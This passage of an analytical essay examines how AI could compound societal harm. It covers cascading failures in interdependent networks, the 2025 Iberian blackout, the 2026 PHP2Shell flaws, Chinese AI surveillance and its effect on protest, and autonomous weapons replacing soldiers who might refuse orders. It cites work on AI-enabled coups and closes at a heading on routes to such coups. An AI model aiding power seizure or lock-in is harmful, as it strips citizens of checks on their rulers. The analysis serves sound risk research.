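*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) makes the best-known mathematical argument that interconnection is dangerous. It models two networks of equal size, such as power stations and the computers that control them. Each station depends on one computer for instructions, and that computer depends on the same station for electricity, so if either fails, the other fails too.

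A power station or computer works only while it remains connected to the main body of its network. This rule allows damage to travel back and forth between the two networks. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), a review, gives an example in which one power station fails and four servers lose electricity. Their loss cuts three more servers off from the main communication network. The power stations that relied on those servers shut down, which isolates more stations, and the blackout eventually covers more than half of the system.

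Buldyrev and colleagues calculated how much random damage such a pair can take. If each network has random links, with an average of four per member, the pair survives until it has lost about 39% of one network's members. A single network of the same kind holds together until it has lost 75%. The working part of a single network shrinks gradually to nothing, whereas that of the pair falls abruptly from about 31% of the members to zero. Well-connected hubs make a single network robust against random damage, but they protect a pair less because a hub in one network may depend on a poorly connected member of the other.

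This result proves that mutual dependence can turn gradual decline into sudden collapse. Whether this happens in a real grid depends on how well the model's assumptions fit that grid. The basic model includes no batteries or repairs, and connections between the networks can only transmit failure.

Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, changed those assumptions. They simulated the physics of electricity in the 2,383-node Polish power grid. When a line fails, its power shifts to other lines, which may then overload hundreds of miles away. They added a communication network that let a control centre detect an overload and reduce supply or demand before the failure could spread.

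They then removed 5% of the nodes at random and varied the share that had a communication link. In a version of the model by Buldyrev and colleagues, every added link between the networks increased the damage. In the more realistic grid, added links reduced it, even when local power cuts could disable the communication equipment. Added links did harm only in an extreme design in which losing a communication node immediately shut down the power equipment attached to it.

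With the physics included, the simulated grid on its own, without the communication network, was more fragile than a simple contagion model would suggest. But the overall finding still undermines a general argument from interconnection to collapse. The danger depends on whether a link carries help as well as damage, and whether each side can run for a while without the other. An AI system that advises a grid's human operators might resemble the safer designs, while one that the grid can't run without would be closer to the extreme design.

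### A toy model of three combined stresses

A small equation can show what people mean when they say that stresses "compound." Let x be a society's institutional capacity, on a scale where 1 means that institutions work well and −1 means that they have collapsed. Let s be the total stress on them. Suppose that capacity changes over time according to

dx/dt = x − x³ − s.

The left side is how fast capacity rises or falls. All the numbers here are invented, and nobody has measured x or s for a real society.

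Without stress, a society's capacity rises to 1 if it starts above 0 and falls to −1 if it starts below 0, so it takes a sudden shock of size 1 to tip a healthy society into collapse. Stress (s) lowers the good state and raises the dividing line until the two meet at an s of about 0.385. Beyond that point, the good state no longer exists.

Three stresses of 0.10 each, for surveillance, automated violence and economic dislocation, bring s to 0.30 if they simply add up. The good state survives, with capacity settling at about 0.79, but the dividing line rises to about 0.34, so a shock of about 0.45 is now enough to tip the society. It has lost a fifth of its capacity but more than half of its safety margin. This illustrates Kasirzadeh's central idea, since the society could have survived the same shock if it had come earlier.

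The society also recovers from small disturbances at less than half its former speed. Slower recovery would be a useful warning sign because people can measure it, for instance by timing how long a city takes to restore services after ordinary storms.

Suppose next that the stresses reinforce one another, so that each pair adds three times its product to the total, s. Each of the three pairs contributes 3 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.03, which raises s from 0.30 to 0.39. The good state vanishes, and the society tips without any shock. With a multiplier below about 2.8, the society would stay in the good state. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing how strongly the harms interact, not only that they do.

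The fall begins slowly because the stress is only just above the limit. If the government cuts s back to 0.30 before capacity drops below 0.34, the society recovers. If it waits too long, even removing all the stress won't help, because −1 is a stable state when s is 0. This is hysteresis, which means that removing the stress that tipped a system does not by itself bring it back. The bad state disappears only if s falls below about −0.385, which requires something that pushes capacity upwards, such as years of foreign aid or a determined rebuilding programme. With no stress, a single sudden gain in capacity of more than 1 would also work, because it would carry the society back over the dividing line.

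Hysteresis makes recovery difficult, but even this equation allows it in two ways. Anyone who argues that a collapse would be permanent has to explain why nobody could bring about either one.

The more serious weakness is that the equation has a stable bad state because its author put one there. Consider a different rule:

dx/dt = 1 − x − s.

A stress of 0.39 now lowers capacity to 0.61, and capacity returns to 1 when the stress ends, so there is no trap. Both equations describe a society that declines under pressure, but they differ in what happens after the pressure lifts. That is the point in dispute, and choosing the first equation doesn't settle it. Showing that a trap exists would require identifying what keeps the society from recovering, such as militias that profit from disorder, or a loss of skills that people can't relearn without the institutions that used to teach them.

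The equation also suits collapse better than lock-in, because a successful dictatorship may have high institutional capacity. To model lock-in, x would have to stand for something else, such as citizens' ability to replace their rulers, and a stress on institutional capacity might not be a stress on that ability.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply in less than half a minute. The event is a good test case for how a cascade starts and stops, although the causes that investigators identified did not involve AI or hackers. It was Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and its first caused by excessive voltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

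About half an hour earlier, power on the European grid had begun to swing back and forth. Spanish and French operators damped the swings, but their measures also reduced the load on transmission lines, which raised the voltage. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room below the level at which generators disconnect to protect themselves. Many wind and solar plants ran on settings that didn't respond to voltage. Operators could lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, but they had to do this manually, and at 12:32 about 42% of the reactor capacity was still unconnected.

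At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 megawatts in the province of Granada disconnected. Within 20 seconds, losses in Badajoz, Seville and other provinces had brought the total to about 2,000 megawatts. Some of these generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so it rose further without them and more generators disconnected, in a reinforcing loop. Automatic defences cut off customers to match the falling supply, but that couldn't stop a cascade driven by high voltage. The grid collapsed at 12:33:24, according to the chronology ENTSO-E (2025) published less than two weeks later.

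Protection devices had cut the main lines to France three seconds before the collapse. A small area of France near the border lost power briefly, but the rest of Europe experienced no significant disturbance. The cross-border links, which might have spread the failure, then helped restore power. Operators restored one line from France at 12:44 and the connection to Morocco at 13:04. Spanish hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power also began to restore the grid. Portugal's two plants with this ability failed to start at first, then succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26, and a line from Spain sped up the work that evening. Portugal's transmission grid was complete again at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00. By 07:00, Spain's grid operator had restored 99.95% of demand (Red Eléctrica, 2025).

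Damian Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, called the blackout "a perfect storm of multiple factors" (Euronews, 2026). Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues dislike this metaphor because it suggests bad luck. Their objection is fair in this case, because the narrow voltage margin and the manual switches existed before the blackout and made the grid vulnerable to a fairly modest loss of generation.

The blackout supports the cascade models because hidden weaknesses built up, the failure spread faster than anyone could react, and a measure that solved one problem contributed to another. The grid also showed a kind of hysteresis, since it stayed down after the disturbance had passed and had to be actively restarted. But engineers had prepared for the restart and completed it in about 16 hours. That short time also implies that most of the equipment had switched itself off before it was seriously damaged.

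An intact neighbour did the most to limit the blackout. An attack on three continents at once, as in the 2040 scenario, would leave fewer neighbours to help. Backup plans can also fail, as Portugal's first restart attempts did. But Spanish hydroelectric plants began restarting on their own within about an hour, so outside help was not the only route to recovery.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

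Shared software is a different kind of dependence. The programming language PHP underpins about 70% of websites, according to an estimate quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). In October 2026, PHP's maintainers repaired two critical flaws, soon known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

Attackers first tried to exploit PHP2Shell on 17 October, four days before the maintainers released patches (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Administrators around the world then rushed to install the patches, some after taking their sites offline. Japanese banks went offline, and the internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempted attacks (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*).

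Very few of the attempts seem to have worked. By 23 October, dozens of experts had told Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability of exploits*, that they knew of no successful attack and that most of the published attack code worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. Within days, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported the first confirmed cases. On 28 October, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, described targeted attacks in which hackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls and reached targets in four countries. Nobody had reported mass exploitation by then.

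Several things limited the damage. The flaws were hard to exploit, the warning was public, and because so many sites depended on the same language, one small group of maintainers could write a repair that almost everyone could use. With hundreds of web languages, any one flaw would have put fewer sites at risk, but hundreds of teams would have needed to be able to respond this quickly.

The remedy didn't reach everyone. Arghire noted that many servers ran outdated versions of PHP, and on 26 October *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a further flaw that would not get an emergency patch. Intruders who want to spy also try to stay hidden, so a week without reports of mass attacks is weaker evidence of safety than a week without power cuts would be. Precautions can also do harm, because a bank that goes offline to avoid an attack still cuts off its customers.

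Detection and response worked well enough here, and no mass attack succeeded. The episode therefore provides little evidence about whether the loss of millions of websites would have spread to food deliveries, wages or public order.

### How well have researchers tested these models on societies?

Even for power grids, much of the evidence comes from comparing one simulation with another. Korkali and colleagues used data from a real grid, but they had to guess the layout of its communication network, and they tested their model against simulated failures. Engineers can at least check the physics. After a blackout, they can also reconstruct events to the second from recorded data, as the ENTSO-E panel did, but nobody has comparable records of a society losing trust in its courts.

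The most basic problem is measurement. Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues say that knowledge of the mechanisms connecting global risks is still shallow, and they call for valid and reliable measures of the main variables. The World Economic Forum has published maps of connected risks for years, but it bases them on surveys of business leaders and experts. The lines on these maps show which risks respondents expect to occur together, and two risks can occur together without either causing the other.

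Researchers also tend to choose their cases from crises that happened. The 2008 crash fits the stress-and-trigger model well, but almost any crash would fit after the fact. A fair test would include similar shocks that did not lead to catastrophe. In October 1987, for example, American share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day, and no recession followed, although someone who believed that markets were close to a tipping point would have had good reason to expect one. To earn more confidence, modellers would have to state in advance which countries are close to a threshold, what would push them over it, and how long they would stay there, and then count the predictions that failed as well as those that succeeded.

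Predictions about a permanent global collapse are hard to test because there has never been one. The closest evidence on recovery comes from archaeology, which can show how quickly past populations recovered from smaller collapses and whether some failed to recover for long periods. But those earlier societies, unlike modern ones, did not depend on electricity.

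## China's use of AI surveillance and its effect on protest

Most links in models of compounding harm have not been tested on real societies, but economists have measured the effect of AI surveillance on protest in China. If surveillance can lock in a government, this should appear early in China, because the ruling Communist Party treats unrest as a serious threat, its police have bought facial-recognition software for more than a decade, and no independent court can stop them.

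### The Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, in northwestern China, run the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines records about the region's people and flags some of them for officials to investigate. About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang. The government began detaining them in large numbers in late 2016, and by 2019 credible estimates of the number held in "political education" camps ran as high as a million. The most detailed account of the platform is Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organization obtained the phone app that officials use to communicate with the IJOP and had a Berlin security company reverse engineer it. The app dated from November 2017, and the investigators could not examine the central system.

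Street cameras, checkpoints and visitor systems in housing compounds send in records automatically, and "wifi sniffers" collect the identifying addresses of nearby phones and computers. Officials enter the rest of the data during home visits, on the street or inside the camps. The app has fields for a person's height, blood type, bank account, relatives and car, among many other details, and links them all to a national identity number.

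The platform then flags people for unusual behavior, such as using more electricity than normal, carrying a phone registered to someone else, or leaving their home district without police permission. The app lists 36 "person types" for special attention, including people who have stopped using a smartphone, people who rarely use their front door, and people who collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm." It also treats 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

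The platform can send a flag to an officer's phone as an "investigative mission." The officer finds the person, asks a set list of questions, sometimes searches the person's phone, and reports whether anything seems suspicious. The platform also generates lists of people for officials to consider detaining. Some of them end up in camps or prisons. Checkpoints keep others from leaving their district or entering public places. According to a leaked bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention.

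Very little of this required advanced AI. Human Rights Watch concluded that much of the platform seemed to run on simple if-then rules, such as telling an officer to investigate when a car's driver is not its registered owner. But it required a lot of labour. From 2014 Xinjiang sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents, about one for every 65 Turkic Muslims in the region. By some accounts the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had one spy for every 66 citizens. The two counts measure different things, but the Xinjiang figure fits poorly with the common argument that digital tools let a ruler watch more people than the Stasi could, with far fewer resources. Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright make this argument in *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020). In Xinjiang the software gave a huge workforce more to do. One official complained that colleagues' eyes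 were red from keeping up with it.

Language models could change this, because they can interpret free text that simple rules can't. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples for a language model that would pick out politically sensitive posts. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and about police who extorted money from business owners. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government entities. One user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and warn of travel by Uyghurs. Both cases suggest that officials want to automate more of this analysis, but neither establishes how well such a system works or that police have put one into service.

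### Do police purchases of AI reduce unrest?

The Xinjiang platform operates alongside mass detention, so nobody can tell from Xinjiang alone how much the software contributes. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) instead compares prefectures, the large districts within provinces, across all of China.

They searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms, and classed about 28,000 of these purchases as public-security contracts. They measured unrest using GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports, which recorded 9,267 unrest events in China between 2014 and 2020. Only about a quarter of these were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for a change of policy, and threats, such as threats to boycott.

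The economists first asked whether unrest leads police to buy AI. They compared each prefecture with itself over time, after removing changes that affected the whole country. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), police purchases of AI rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely increased beforehand and fell back later, which suggests that police were responding to the unrest rather than anticipating it.

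A factory closure might still cause both unrest and a change in police budgets, so Beraja and colleagues looked for unrest that was partly due to chance. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a local thunderstorm may affect whether anyone turns out, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy facial recognition. An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measurements, combined with one another and with whether unrest was occurring elsewhere. Unrest predicted in this way also increased purchases, by an estimated 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The algorithm divides the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 runs with different random starting points was 0.24. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but it does appear to be positive.

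Whether the purchases work is harder to establish. Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look as though it causes unrest. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether the same favourable weather produces less unrest where police already own more AI. Leaving out the controls, their model is

unrest = a × AI + b × weather + c × (AI × weather),

where "AI" is the stock of public-security AI bought up to the previous quarter and "weather" measures how favourable conditions are to unrest. The estimate of b is about 0.92 and that of c is about −0.23. In a prefecture with an average stock of AI, weather that is one standard deviation more favourable raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock is one standard deviation higher, the same weather raises it by only 0.69. The AI has removed about a quarter of the effect.

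Several checks support this reading. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside public security made no clear difference to unrest, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run local governments that like new technology. Cameras alone did little, but cameras combined with facial recognition reduced the weather's effect on unrest by at least half. Controlling for past police hiring barely changed the result.

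The estimate is imprecise, however. In the simplest version of the model, the 95% confidence interval runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The stock of AI, unlike the weather, isn't random, so prefectures that bought more may have differed in ways that nobody measured. The unrest data also come from news reports, so if police who invest in surveillance get better at keeping incidents out of the news, some of the apparent reduction in unrest is only a reduction in reporting. Beraja and colleagues partly answer this concern by arguing that Chinese censors have generally tolerated reports of local unrest, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity.

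### How the suppliers benefit

Beraja and colleagues also studied the firms that sold the software. They counted the new programs each firm registered with the government after its first public-security contract in a prefecture where unrest had recently been above the median. Over the two years after the contract, these firms produced about ten more programs than they otherwise would have, an increase of almost half. About five of these were for commercial customers such as shops. The firms had not been growing unusually fast before they won the contracts.

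Data is a likely reason, since a firm with access to many faces can train better software. In 2018, for example, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. Firms that won such contracts were about three times as likely to begin exporting. The economists found no sign that the contracts hurt other facial-recognition firms, but they could not tell whether the contracts drew talent away from other kinds of technology.

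"AI-tocracy" concludes that AI and autocracy reinforce each other. Unrest leads police to buy AI, the purchases suppress unrest and improve the firms' products, and better products strengthen the regime further. If this is right, the feedback could contribute to lock-in, because purchases made to suppress unrest would also improve the tools for suppressing it.

Police buy more AI after unrest, so if AI reduces unrest, it also reduces the pressure to buy more. This part of the loop is balancing feedback, and by itself it would make purchases level off. The loop keeps growing only if police go on buying in quiet times or if commercial sales pay for further progress. The extra commercial programs make the second possibility believable. But Beraja and colleagues did not test whether the software that firms wrote after winning contracts suppressed unrest better than the software they had sold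 before, so that link in the loop is an inference.

In a footnote, they say their findings do not mean that China's political stability "is primarily achieved through AI technology (yet)." The Communist Party had ruled for more than sixty years before the contracts in their data began, and it survived the mass protests of 1989 without facial recognition.

### Exports of surveillance technology

The loop could matter beyond China if other governments can buy the resulting technology. In a second study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the same economists (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) used company announcements and news reports to identify 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. China sold the most, with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. American exports went mainly to established democracies, while China's were split almost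 evenly between those and other countries. AI was the only advanced technology that China was especially likely to sell to autocracies and weak democracies.

These governments were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of domestic unrest. Their purchases of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern, but their purchases of other advanced Chinese technology did not. Established democracies were no more likely to buy the surveillance AI in years of unrest. Buying it during unrest resembles what the Chinese police do at home, and suggests that buyers want the technology at least partly to control opponents.

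It is much less clear whether the imports work as these governments intend. Countries that imported more Chinese AI during periods of unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline, but Beraja and colleagues don't claim that the imports caused this. A ruler who has decided to crack down may buy cameras and rig elections as part of the same plan. They also found a similar, though less certain, decline where such governments bought American AI.

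In their data, only one of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported an above-median amount of Chinese AI during periods of high unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. The difference rests on just the six countries that became consolidated democracies. If those six had been distributed at random among the 44, one or none would have been heavy importers about 11% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that surveillance keeps rulers in power, though it is a reason to keep watching these countries.

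### Do dictatorships with more digital repression last longer?

Kendall-Taylor and colleagues examined 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year, of which 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017. The survivors had significantly higher average levels of digital repression, which includes censorship and internet shutdowns as well as surveillance. Dictatorships that used more digital repression also faced fewer protests. In Cambodia, one of their examples, an internet provider temporarily blocked Facebook after a disputed election in 2013, and the authorities in one province closed more than 40 internet cafés. The next year the government announced a team to monitor online opposition. The country had 36 antigovernment protests in 2014 and only one in 2017. The government had also used brute force against the protesters, so the decline can't be attributed to the digital measures alone.

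The essay concludes that digital autocracies have become "far more durable." But in the working paper behind it, *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) report that the link between digital repression and regime survival is fairly small and statistically insignificant, and say they can't establish that it is causal. Their evidence that digital repression reduces protest is stronger.

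Digital repression and long rule could go together even if surveillance doesn't prolong anyone's rule. A rich and well-organized dictatorship can afford better technology and would probably last longer anyway. A ruler who expects to stay in office for decades also has more reason to invest in a system that takes years to build. Timing may matter too, because digital repression became more common during the period. A regime that fell in 2002 had little chance to adopt it, while one that survived to 2017 had fifteen more years to do so. Unless the comparison accounts for this, the technology will seem to have kept regimes in power when it was partly their survival that gave them time to adopt it.

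Kendall-Taylor and colleagues also point out that the typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted almost 25 since. A decline in coups is another possible explanation. In their data, coups removed about a third of the dictatorships that fell in the earlier period but only about 9% of those that fell between 2001 and 2017. Fewer coups would lengthen the average dictatorship even without digital tools. Those tools may also have helped prevent coups, since rulers can use them to watch their own officials, but the cross-country figures on protest don't test that.

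Frantz and colleagues found that dictatorships that rely more on digital repression also use torture and imprisonment more. Surveillance apparently accompanies violence rather than replacing it, and it helps police decide whom to arrest, as it did in Xinjiang.

### The protests of November 2022

On 24 November 2022, a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed at least ten people. Much of the city had been under lockdown for more than three months as part of China's "zero-COVID" policy. Many people believed barriers had kept residents from escaping, which officials denied. Crowds marched through Urumqi the next night. Within days, protests had spread to Shanghai, Beijing, Chengdu, Wuhan and other cities, and to dozens of university campuses. Many protesters held up blank sheets of paper to mock the censors. In Shanghai, some called for Xi Jinping, the Communist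 Party's leader, to resign.

These protests began in China's most closely watched region, when the country was already the world's largest exporter of surveillance AI. But by most accounts, the marchers in Urumqi were mainly Han Chinese, China's majority group, and few Uyghurs dared to join them. Surveillance may have deterred the Uyghurs, who had the most reason to fear it.

Elsewhere, surveillance worked mostly after protests had taken place. Police traced people whose phones had been near the protests, stopped passers-by to look for foreign apps, and detained participants over the following weeks. The street protests soon faded. But on 7 December the government abandoned most of its lockdown and testing rules, which it had defended for almost three years.

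Other pressures also contributed to this change. Officials had already relaxed some rules on 11 November, the Omicron variant was spreading faster than they could contain it, and mass testing was draining local budgets. The protests probably affected the timing more than the eventual decision. Even so, citizens who could not vote out their leaders openly opposed a central policy, and it ended soon afterward. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that surveillance had already closed off every way of influencing the state.

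*AI-tocracy* covers mostly local incidents, in which police can identify a few organizers and visit them at home. In 2022 hundreds of millions of people had the same grievance at the same time, and they learned from a single event that others shared it. A tool that reduces a local response by a quarter may do much less against a national one. An earlier episode suggests the same limit. In June 2022, officials in Henan province turned the COVID health codes of more than 1,300 people red to stop them from traveling to protest. Many were customers of rural banks that had frozen their deposits. The public was furious, and the authorities punished five officials. In July a large crowd of depositors demonstrated in the provincial capital anyway.

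The regime comfortably survived the protests of 2022. Its retreat may have helped by removing the grievance before the protests could turn into a wider movement. These events are good evidence that surveillance does not prevent mass protest, but they do little to show that it fails to protect a regime.

### What frightened people hide from their rulers

Surveillance may also leave rulers less able to see such protests coming. *Now Out of Never* (1991), by the economist Timur Kuran, argues that Eastern Europe's 1989 revolutions surprised almost everyone, including the secret police, because people who feared punishment had pretended to support the government. Kuran calls this preference falsification. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must protest before he or she will risk joining.

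In a hypothetical town of ten people, one will protest alone, two will each join once two others are protesting, and the other seven need three, four, and so on up to nine. One person protests and nobody follows. But if one of the two people who needed two companions becomes slightly angrier and needs only one, that person joins the first, which brings out a third, then a fourth, until all ten are protesting. An observer the day before would have seen a single protester in either case.

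In this example, surveillance raises thresholds by making protest more dangerous, so people in the town can get angrier before they protest. It also gives them more reason to hide their anger, so the ruler can't tell how close the town is to mass protest. A fire that lowers many thresholds on the same night can then produce a crowd that nobody predicted.

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace extended the argument to AI in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022). In a dictatorship, much of the data a machine-learning system learns from comes from people who are careful about what they say. A ruler who trusts the system may believe that a policy is popular, press on with it, and punish anyone who reports otherwise, which makes the next round of data worse. Better software doesn't solve this, because the data never contained the missing information. Farrell, Newman and Wallace worry that such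 a ruler could become both more dangerous and less secure.

Frantz and colleagues rate the technology's usefulness to rulers more highly. They note that Chinese censors often leave up complaints about local corruption because these help the leadership monitor its officials. New tools may also record what people do, which is harder to fake than what they say. Phone locations show who attended a meeting, even if everyone there praises the government afterwards.

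Both sides are partly right, because rulers need more than one kind of information. Data on behaviour can identify an organizer, but it is much less useful for predicting what millions of obedient people would do if they saw others protesting, since they haven't done it yet and may not know themselves. The Xinjiang app, for example, can flag to an officer that a household is using too much electricity, but can't show why. It also scores officials on the tasks they complete, which gives them a reason to report something even when they have found nothing useful.

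China's leaders may have misjudged the public before the 2022 protests, or they may equally have known that people were unhappy and decided that the policy was worth the anger. Outsiders can't yet tell which. The argument that they misjudged the public would be more convincing if somebody could show what was in the leadership's own reports that autumn.

Dependence on the technology is a related weakness. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Strong Yet Brittle* argues that digital authoritarianism gives a regime strengths but will also become its "Achilles' Heel," partly because rulers increasingly need information technology for economic growth and for running the state. Replacing patrol officers with cameras leaves a government badly exposed if the cameras fail.

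### Durability or cheaper repression?

The evidence that AI makes repression cheaper is fairly good. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. Xinjiang is a partial exception, because the authorities there chose to watch everyone closely and needed a very large number of officials to do it. Cheaper repression is a serious harm because it lets a government control people it would once have found too expensive to watch, and lets poorer states use methods that once required an organization like the Stasi.

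The evidence that AI surveillance makes regimes more durable is much weaker. It consists of a plausible mechanism, a moderate and uncertain effect on local unrest, and cross-country patterns that could have other causes. None of the research comes close to testing whether a regime has become permanent, and data that end in 2020 or 2021 can't show what language models may add.

A rough calculation shows how much longer a dictatorship might last if surveillance kept protests from ever bringing it down. Suppose it has a constant 3% chance of falling each year, so that it would last another 33 years on average. According to Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, protests brought down 10 of the 44 dictatorships that fell between 2000 and 2017. If surveillance had prevented all ten of these falls and changed nothing else, the annual chance would be about 2.3% and the average about 43 years. Another 19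 regimes lost power through elections, many of which followed mass protests. Preventing those losses as well would reduce the annual chance to about 1% and raise the average to about 98 years.

Ninety-eight years would be a catastrophe for the people who lived through them, and a regime might use the time to eliminate other ways its rule could end. But for surveillance to produce lock-in, it would also have to protect rulers from threats other than protest, such as coups, disputed successions, foreign rivals and troops who refuse to fire.

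## Autonomous weapons and soldiers' refusal to fire on citizens

A ruler can use surveillance to identify opponents, but still needs a great many people to arrest them or shoot at them. David Hume wrote in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that a sultan might drive his unarmed subjects "like brute beasts," but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion." Even guards who serve only for pay or out of fear can refuse orders, and a ruler cannot survive if enough of them do.

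Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd because they have relatives in it or fear a trial under the next government. Replacing them with autonomous weapons, which pick their own targets, would remove these reasons for refusal. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) extends Hume's argument to the whole state, arguing that even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, and that advanced AI could replace both. How much this matters depends on how often refusal has stopped a ruler, and on how much of a soldier's work machines can do.

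### Leipzig, Beijing and Moscow

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through the centre of Leipzig against East Germany's communist government. Several thousand armed police, soldiers and workers' militiamen were waiting, and hospitals had stocked extra blood. Some militiamen had failed to report, but most of the force turned up and nobody mutinied. The decision whether to use force fell to Helmut Hackenberg, the acting district party chief, who phoned Egon Krenz in Berlin for instructions. Krenz promised to call back. The crowd was far larger than the police had planned for, and with no answer from Berlin, Hackenberg and the local police chief told their men to hold back unless attacked. Krenz called to approve after the marchers had passed.

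The people who held back in Leipzig were therefore mainly officials. They feared a bloody clash that they might not win, and three local party secretaries had already joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. Their restraint mattered greatly. Bigger marches followed, the party leader Erich Honecker fell nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened within a month. But Soviet troops in East Germany had also stayed in their barracks, so the government lacked the outside help that had saved it in 1953.

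Refusal reached higher ranks in Beijing but achieved less. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops into the city to enforce martial law against student protesters. He thought the protests were a political problem that the army should not settle. Seven retired senior commanders signed a letter against using troops. When the first columns tried to enter, residents surrounded the trucks and argued with the soldiers, and the columns withdrew.

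China's leaders then looked for people who would obey. They replaced Xu, brought in units from several regions and sent them towards Tiananmen Square from different directions on the night of 3 June. Soldiers killed at least hundreds of people, and possibly thousands. The 38th Group Army, now under other officers, did some of the worst killing. A court-martial sentenced Xu to five years in prison. The refusals and the blocked roads had delayed the crackdown by about two weeks but did not prevent it.

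Refusal came closest to deciding the outcome in Moscow. On 19 August 1991, a group of senior Soviet officials announced that they had taken over from Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into the city. Boris Yeltsin, whom Russians had elected president two months earlier, held out in the parliament building with a large crowd around it. The plotters planned to storm it in the early hours of 21 August, but officers of Alpha, the KGB special unit that was to lead the assault, refused to take part. They expected to kill many civilians, and they remembered Vilnius that January, when Alpha had helped to seize a television tower, more than a dozen civilians had died, and politicians in Moscow had denied responsibility. Several generals, including Pavel Grachev, the commander of the paratroopers, were hedging or openly opposed. The coup collapsed later that day.

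Two years later Yeltsin himself wanted the parliament cleared, and the army shelled it for him. Grachev, by then defence minister, directed the operation after some hesitation. The 1991 officers' willingness to attack the building evidently depended on who gave the order, whether that person had the right to give it, and who was likely to be in power soon afterwards.

Autonomous weapons would have mattered more in some of these three cases than in others. The plotters in Moscow needed to take one building in one night, and a few hundred reliable machines might have done it when Alpha refused. In Beijing the leaders found enough soldiers anyway, so machines would mainly have saved them two weeks. Leipzig is harder to judge because nobody in Berlin gave a clear order to shoot. Someone would still have had to give that order to machines, although Krenz might have found the decision easier if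 he hadn't had to wonder whether the militia would obey.

### What makes an army defect

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns to overthrow a government or expel an occupier between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. They attribute this partly to large, peaceful crowds being better at winning over soldiers, who can see people like themselves in the crowd and have less to fear from it. Cause and effect are hard to separate, because soldiers also desert governments that are already losing.

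Eva Bellin's work on the Arab uprisings of 2011 focuses on how rulers built their armies. Officers who owe their careers to an institution with its own rules can expect to outlast the president, so they have less reason to kill protesters for him. The armies of Tunisia and Egypt let their presidents fall. In Syria, the Assad family had filled the most important units with members of its own Alawite minority, and those units fired on protesters for years. Bahrain's Sunni monarchy faced a mainly Shia crowd. It had recruited many of its police abroad, and it also brought in Saudi troops.

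Rulers therefore had ways to reduce the risk of refusal long before autonomous weapons existed. These methods are expensive and can lose their effect over time. In December 2024 the Syrian army, exhausted and badly paid, collapsed within two weeks of the start of a rebel offensive. Autonomous weapons don't lose morale as those soldiers did, but they still depend on a supply of spare parts.

*Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh's study of military coups, argues that soldiers in a coup badly want to avoid fighting one another, so each tries to join the side they expect the others to join. Plotters often win by seizing a radio station and making victory look certain. A ruler with a modest fleet of dependable autonomous weapons could similarly convince wavering troops that resistance was hopeless, even if the fleet was too small to replace the army.

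### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

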